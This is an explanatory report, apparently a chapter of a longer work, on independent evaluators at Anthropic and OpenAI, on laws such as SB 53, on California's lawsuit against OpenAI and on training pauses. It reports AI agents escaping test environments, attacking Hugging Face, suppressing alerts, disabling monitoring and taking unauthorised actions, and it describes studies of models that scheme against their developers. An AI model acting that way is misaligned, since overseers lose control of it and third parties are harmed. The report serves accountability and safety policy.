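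Staff may otherwise share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share such details after an internal review when the question justifies it. The team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

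METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted text. These terms are much better than those of the summer exercise at OpenAI, where METR could not disclose that a redaction existed.

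Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators:

- In the lowest tier, they investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report on these terms.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
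- The highest tier adds employee-like access. METR was its only member in October.

Anthropic says that evaluators of the most advanced models need expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's terms do not give it that freedom to publish, although Anthropic said it would consider expanding them after the review.

Reuters reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought tighter terms, with significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

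### Accenture and the question of payment

On 18 September, Anthropic named its first partner, the for-profit consulting company Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will assess the alignment of Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and try to make them misbehave. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

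Anthropic pays Accenture directly, as Gujarat's factories paid their auditors before the experiment there. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says it is paying because the work is urgent, and that governments or a shared pool should eventually fund it.

Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic presents this as useful experience, and it may well be, but a consultancy has little reason to embarrass a company whose models its clients use. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They opposed using any evaluator that a leading AI company owns or governs, that has other significant business with one, or whose payment depends on its findings. Accenture would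 fail the condition on other business if it does much consulting work with Anthropic's models.

METR has a stronger claim to independence, since Anthropic expected METR to use its own funds and METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

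In September Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. By mid-October only METR had that level of access. Anthropic's other partnerships, including the one with Faculty, were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into.

### OpenAI's four agreements

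On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; METR; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September.

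thezvi quotes the main terms for all four, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own in more detail:

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
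| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Access to staff | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Researchers who can provide context | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
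| Attestation | Needed for facts that Apollo learns only from employees | Unclear | Not among the terms Transluce lists | Unclear |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | A report, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. It will see saved versions of the model from different stages and records of what the model did. OpenAI admits this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

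Apollo's six researchers will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers' safeguards, and whether tests can provoke a model into doing so. They will also look for such attempts during internal use and assess whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because providing it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to withhold anything just because it makes the company look bad.

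Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI supplies computing, devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. The team can ask for more access and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce will have access to at least one model otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, but it cannot publish any results about that model. Outsiders can already test released models to some extent, so the restriction covers the work that no other outsider could do. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members could act on it, though the public will have to trust them to do so.

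Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an inspection. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### What the critics object to

Many AI safety researchers thought the terms fell far short of Altman's promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other.

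OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. It could therefore leave out everyone who knows that someone switched off a safeguard, just as a host that picks which sites inspectors visit can keep them away from a violation.

If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo, its researchers must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report something therefore risks the company learning of it. The prisoners Sweden's ambassador visited faced a far more dangerous version of this problem, because the warden was in the room.

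OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

All three former employees see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have real employee-level access and are not there to do one specific job. Mikita Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week. He said he asked colleagues why the negotiation was necessary when Altman had already promised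 employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

Under the attestation rule, Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An attestation is a formal statement by the inspected party that a fact is true, which the assessor may then cite. The rule makes some sense, because an employee can be mistaken or bear a grudge. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

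How much readers can learn from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses to confirm harmless facts. Suppose 20% of the facts Apollo asks about are damaging, and OpenAI refuses to confirm 60% of the damaging ones but only 10% of the harmless ones. A refusal then raises the probability that the fact is damaging from 20% to 60%. If OpenAI refused both kinds equally often, the probability would stay at 20%.

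The most serious objection is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI could skip a test that its Preparedness Framework requires, and Apollo could still find no sign of subversion and METR could still find a well-behaved model. Transluce's follow-up in early 2027 may come closer to a compliance review, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results affect decisions to release a model.

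### The companies' replies

OpenAI told the broadcaster NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group and have a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

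The lack of industry standards is a weak defence of these limits, though it explains why agreements differ. Altman had set his own standard by promising employee-like access. A month earlier, Anthropic had given METR wider access, also without an industry standard to follow.

Security is a better reason for caution. Both companies worry that evaluators could pass secrets to competitors, and many facts that matter for judging a model's risks are also commercially valuable. Evaluators have their own rules to prevent leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a closed group within METR may see. Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical and bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

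Charnock and colleagues expect on-site work to allow stronger security than remote testing, because the company can keep sensitive systems within its own building. But they acknowledge that on-site evaluators will come across more secrets, sometimes by accident. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off the premises, and making them wait before joining a competitor.

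These measures could also let evaluators access Slack. Staff messages contain personal matters and unrelated secrets, so OpenAI has good reason not to share all of them. It could let evaluators use company devices to search the channels about the model they are assessing, and it could give a reason whenever it withholds a message.

### Measuring the agreements against GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that any embedded assessment has to settle, and recommend an answer to each. METR's terms at Anthropic are closer to their recommendations than OpenAI's pilots are:

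| Question | What GovAI recommends | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and alignment | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Mainly alignment; a broader test of monitoring is under discussion |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents, on a par with comparable employees | Roughly on a par, with three excluded categories | Selected models, records and staff |
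| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Amodei promised ongoing access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents | Incidents are within scope | At agreed times |
| On what terms? | Access, security, independence and legal protection settled in advance | Binding agreements; a team separate from the rest of METR | An agreed scope for each pilot; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
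| What does the public learn? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | Reports without a veto; METR can dispute redactions | Reports after redaction; none of Transluce's results on internal-only models |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | Unclear | For Transluce, executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

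Outside evaluators in OpenAI's short pilots would probably miss changes made after the pilots end. If Transluce leaves in mid-January and staff weaken a test in February, no outsider will be there to notice. GovAI accepts periodic visits as a temporary measure where continuous assessment is not yet feasible.

Escalation is the only issue on which Transluce's terms are clearer than the published account of METR's. Transluce can take a disagreement over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and finally to the committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

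Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model is not enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers do not share. It says evaluators also need to see earlier versions of the model and the rewards it received during training. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI meets part of this standard. OpenAI has agreed to provide relevant training runs, including rewards and the available reasoning, and to let Apollo query intermediate versions.

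TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo also considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment, including access to all relevant records even when a developer might want to hide unfavourable information. The pilot does not grant this much access. Apollo did secure the right, which it considers essential, to describe the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

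The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluations, has endorsed embedded assessments and outlined the minimum conditions for them to be credible. Transluce will use the Forum's AEF-1 standard to document the conditions it worked under. If the other assessors did the same, readers could compare the access each had without piecing it together from separate announcements.

### Waiting for the first reports

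No report from the new embedded programmes seems to have appeared by late November 2026. Transluce was due to start in early December, and Apollo had not said when its four months would begin.

The closest thing to a first report came from a separate METR project at Anthropic that began before Amodei's pledge. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of their progress, and interviews with researchers. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of the conclusions matched his own.

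McCandlish also wrote that the company had "redacted a lot", and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said revealing what was driving the speedup would give away commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worried about. That is a reasonable argument for hiding technical methods, but it would be a much weaker one for hiding whether staff had followed a safety procedure, so a compliance report should need fewer redactions.

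If METR's embedded team follows GovAI's advice to publish at least once a quarter, its first report on Anthropic will be due by mid-January 2027.

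## Laws and lawsuits that hold AI developers to their stated policies

METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, and OpenAI decides whether its four assessors come back after their pilots. Laws can take some of that choice away from the companies. California's SB 53 makes companies publish their safety policies and punishes them for breaking those policies or lying about them. Illinois' SB 315 provides for a mandatory annual independent audit of compliance, starting in 2028.

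### How SB 53 turns a policy into a duty

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a different AI safety bill, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes SB 53 as the first American law to regulate the developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The law took effect in January 2026.

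The strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that explains, among other things, its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it makes sure staff follow the framework. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

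A separate clause forbids the company to make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, so the attorney general doesn't have to show that anybody was deceived.

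Suppose a company's framework promises to test, before releasing any model, whether it could help someone make bioweapons. Staff skip the test for one model, and the company announces that it followed its framework. The attorney general could seek one penalty for the skipped test and another for the false announcement. If the framework had promised only "appropriate" testing, he would have to show that skipping the test could not reasonably count as appropriate, which is much harder.

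SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety for a company's framework. The attorney general can enforce compliance with a weak policy but cannot make the company write a stronger one. The company may also weaken its policy whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the change. Until it does, the law binds the company to the existing dated text.

Under SB 53, no inspectors visit companies, so the state has to rely on what companies send it, what their staff report and what the attorney general can demand in an investigation. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so investigators could later compare the two versions. Companies also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. The law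 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers.

Companies must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, but the definition is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies might therefore never have to tell the state about an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone.

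### An early accusation

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars if an investigation upheld the accusation, but the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

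OpenAI said it had complied. According to Fortune, the company explained that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. This defence is awkward because OpenAI wrote the ambiguous language, but it could work in court, where pointing to a plausible reading of its own policy would help a company show that it acted reasonably and in good faith. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to write vague policies, which are easier to defend, even though clear ones would help them avoid disputes.

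The penalty is also small for companies of this size. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attorney general finds out and wins if a developer releases a model without a promised test. A $1 million penalty then deters the developer only if it would gain less than $500,000 by skipping the test. A company at the law's $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in $500,000 in about nine hours. Several violations would raise the total penalty, and the publicity might cost the company more than the penalty.

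### California's case against OpenAI

California's largest case so far began with the July attack on Hugging Face. In late September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

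The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office relies on two laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state considers the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users greater than the social value of unsafe testing.

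The older laws have an advantage here because much of SB 53 concerns catastrophes, and nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face attack. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can challenge any business statement likely to mislead the public, without proving that the company intended to deceive. That law also bans "unlawful" business practices, so the state can rely on breaches of other statutes.

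The state's central allegation is that OpenAI described its testing as much safer than it was. The complaint and the passages quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) set these assurances against what the state says happened:

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What the state alleges | Evidence the state cites |
|---|---|---|
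| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems | OpenAI's own account that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| Its test environments were secure enough to contain the models | The environment was flawed and exploitable | Hundreds of agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days |
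| It monitored its models robustly | Its monitoring had alarming gaps | OpenAI's report in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
| It applied suitable safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections during training and experiments | The difference between its released models and those it was testing |

Some of these allegations will be easier to prove than others. The agents plainly got out, but a company can monitor its systems constantly and still miss an attack. Whether OpenAI misled the public will depend on exactly what it said and when. The claim about safeguards may depend on whether OpenAI promised them for all models or only for released ones. Testers often have a good reason to remove a filter, since they can't measure how dangerous a model is if the filter keeps it from attempting the task.

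That makes the test environment more important. In August, the attorneys general of several states wrote to OpenAI that the company had let the agent run without the filters it uses to block risky cyber activity and had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). If this is right, OpenAI removed the filters because it was relying on isolation that it had not checked.

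The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Of the complaint's claims, this is the closest to a compliance review. Outsiders can't read a company's internal policies, and none of OpenAI's four pilot assessments checks whether staff follow them. But a court can order the company to hand over the policies and the records of what staff did.

### What the subpoenas produced

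According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that some may have been minor. Even so, a government with legal powers learned about incidents that voluntary disclosure and outside research had not revealed.

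The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of and answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state has a total from OpenAI but cannot check whether it is, in nuclear inspectors' terms, correct or complete. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

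Investigators also need records to be preserved. South Africa had destroyed most of its weapons documents before it invited inspectors in. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve everything related to the break-in. A company that destroyed records after receiving such a letter would risk court penalties separate from the original dispute.

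### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) lists the steps he cited, including publishing a technical report, commissioning and publishing an independent one, notifying affected organisations and strengthening safeguards.

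NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. This helps OpenAI if the question is whether its precautions were unusually poor. It helps less against the claim that OpenAI misled the public, because a company that knows the whole industry struggles to contain its agents has more reason to be careful about promising to contain its own. It may also support the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable.

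In court, OpenAI cites the independent report, a voluntary outside review, as evidence of openness, while the state relies heavily on the company's own disclosures to argue that its testing was unsafe. Other developers may publish fewer reports if they expect them to be used in complaints, unless a law requires them to publish.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. How the court counts violations may matter more than the amount set for each one. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it counted a million users who had each read a misleading statement, they would come to $5 billion.

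A court order could have a larger effect than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework on its own, but it would need the court's permission to change an order and could be held in contempt for disobeying it.

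No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta promoted the case in his newsletter on 22 November, but mentioned no new step in the proceedings.

### Private plaintiffs and the Federal Trade Commission

Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but they generally have to show that they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (12 November 2026), four advocacy groups ask a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

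The groups' argument is much broader than the state's. They quote the companies' leaders on the chance of catastrophe and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm and no reliable way to control their systems. In effect, they object that the companies' safety policies would be inadequate even if followed. A judge can fairly readily compare a promise with a server log, but whether anyone can develop frontier AI safely is a much larger question, which a court may prefer to leave to legislators.

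An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had also opened an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC's main power in such cases comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A false claim about a safeguard can be deceptive if it matters to customers, even if no law required the safeguard.

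The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5, but it can obtain an order, and breaking the order can be very expensive. Facebook accepted one in 2012 over its privacy promises. The order required an independent assessment every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which found its privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. By then the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. The assessments had not exposed the problem, but in 2019 the FTC decided that Facebook had broken the order, and the company paid $5 billion.

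### Which laws send in an outsider

Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires an outside audit. Under SB 53, a developer must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators to assess a new model's catastrophic risks, but if it used none, it can comply by saying so. The RAISE Act creates a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

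The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate a model itself if the company's documents are not enough to establish compliance or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk. Neither state law contains this power. A companion document that companies can choose to sign, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, covers evaluators hired by the developer.

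| | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider can examine | What is public | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | Whatever the developer allows | The framework, and the role of outside evaluators | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | No outside auditor; a state office oversees developers | The information developers must file | The framework, and the office's annual reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
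| EU AI Act | The Commission, which may appoint independent experts | The model, through remote access or other technical means, including source code | The Act does not require the Commission to publish its evaluation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on the model or its withdrawal |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Enough of the model to test it properly | A summary, where this helps to assess or reduce risks | No penalty of its own, but the Commission can enforce the Act |

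For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine is €600 million. The Commission can also send experts whom the developer neither chose nor pays, which removes the conflict of interest that undermined Gujarat's pollution audits. But this power does not establish regular visits, and the Commission may seldom use it.

The Code's evaluators mostly test models, while the developer itself assesses each year whether it has followed its own framework and whether the framework is still good enough. A developer also doesn't have to use outside evaluators if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help train more.

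The annual audit under Illinois' SB 315 is closer to the compliance review that Homewood and colleagues proposed, except that the company cannot decline it. The audit could cover the whole year's records, whereas OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months.

The 2025 version of California bill SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary, but it would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That protection would have given them a strong incentive to let auditors in, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The state could have limited this problem by revoking the approval of careless certifiers, provided it noticed them before someone was hurt.

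AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and meet standards of conduct and independence, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. It would not require any developer to hire an auditor. A register would help a law like SB 315 work, but Gujarat's auditors also needed qualifications and certificates, and many still filed false readings.

### The White House Accord

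On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. The agreement is nonbinding, as NPR notes, so the government can't fine a company for failing to appoint an auditor or for ignoring the auditor's findings.

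The Accord covers more of the leading American developers than any embedded programme does, and a company that had signed alongside its rivals might find it embarrassing to withdraw. The Accord could also gain some legal force indirectly, because the FTC or a state could sue a company for deception if it told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had. The case would be much weaker if the company admitted that it had not appointed an auditor.

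### The argument over compulsory audits

The main argument for compulsory audits is that the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer for them. A law can require audits of every large developer, which would also help each one judge whether its competitors are keeping their promises.

California's experience supports this argument up to a point. The state could demand answers from OpenAI, but had to sue when the company allegedly gave very few. An auditor with a right to see the incident log would not have had to ask for the total number of incidents, but would still have needed some way to check that staff had logged every one.

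The most serious objection to these laws is that companies may respond by promising less. If an auditor checks every commitment and each breach can lead to a penalty, a cautious lawyer will advise replacing "we will test every model" with "we will test models as appropriate". Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. The company gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision, but the law did make an ambitious pledge riskier to keep in a written policy. Legislators can counter this by writing some of the commitments into law, though they would then have to decide which tests and safeguards are good enough in a field that changes every few months.

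If every large developer had to be audited each year, some of the work would probably go to the big accounting firms, which could check signatures and dates but might not recognise a badly designed test.

Developers also have a fair complaint about security. They already worry about leaks from evaluators they chose, and they can't easily refuse an auditor when the law requires an audit. One stolen file could contain a model that was very expensive to train, so a law that requires audits should also allow managed access.

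A clean audit can also make people less careful. Ali Enterprises had a safety certificate when its workers died behind locked exits, and PwC's clean reports did not protect Facebook's users. This risk is greatest when an audit shields the company from lawsuits, as SB 813 proposed, because injured people lose some of their power to challenge an auditor's mistake. The risk is smaller if the auditor discloses what it could not see and the company remains liable for what the auditor missed.

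## Announced pauses in AI training and proposed speed limits

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had stopped, or would delay, parts of their AI training. A developer first pretrains a model on a large amount of text, then improves it with reinforcement learning, and then runs the finished model for customers and its own staff (inference). Each pause halted only part of this work.

### What stopped and what carried on

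OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had completed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, but was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later said that the large run had restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

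OpenAI had also restricted how its researchers used existing models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, after the attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then set up a more limited way to run code and assessed jobs individually before letting them resume.

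The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. "With tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. When the pause ended, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not mention pretraining, which may never have stopped.

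OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements could have believed that the pause was still in force. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet, and the company says it fixed the weaknesses they used.

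Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, connects the pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions.

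No outsider appears to have confirmed any of these pauses. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra's release. The official was repeating the company's own statement, which concerned a release rather than training. Researchers from METR and Redwood were working at OpenAI until 11 August, but their job was to test its monitoring of agents.

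In *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) describes online commenters who asked what proof users would see that OpenAI had met its own safety standard. One wondered whether other companies would start to blame safety for training runs that were going badly, since outsiders could hardly tell the difference.

The companies probably did stop what they said they had stopped. The engineers on a training run would know if it were still going, and a leak would be very embarrassing. But this is a much weaker reason for confidence than a record an outsider had checked.

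### Amodei's five principles

During the August pause, Sam Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards and that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. But companies may not be free to agree on a slower pace. In his September essay, Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

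On 30 November he proposed legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants progress to slow down enough for companies to manage its risks. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
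2. The government or licensed outsiders would test the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work in each company with employee-like access.
4. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

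The fourth principle is the speed limit. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. He suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical article on a site that reposts news and commentary.

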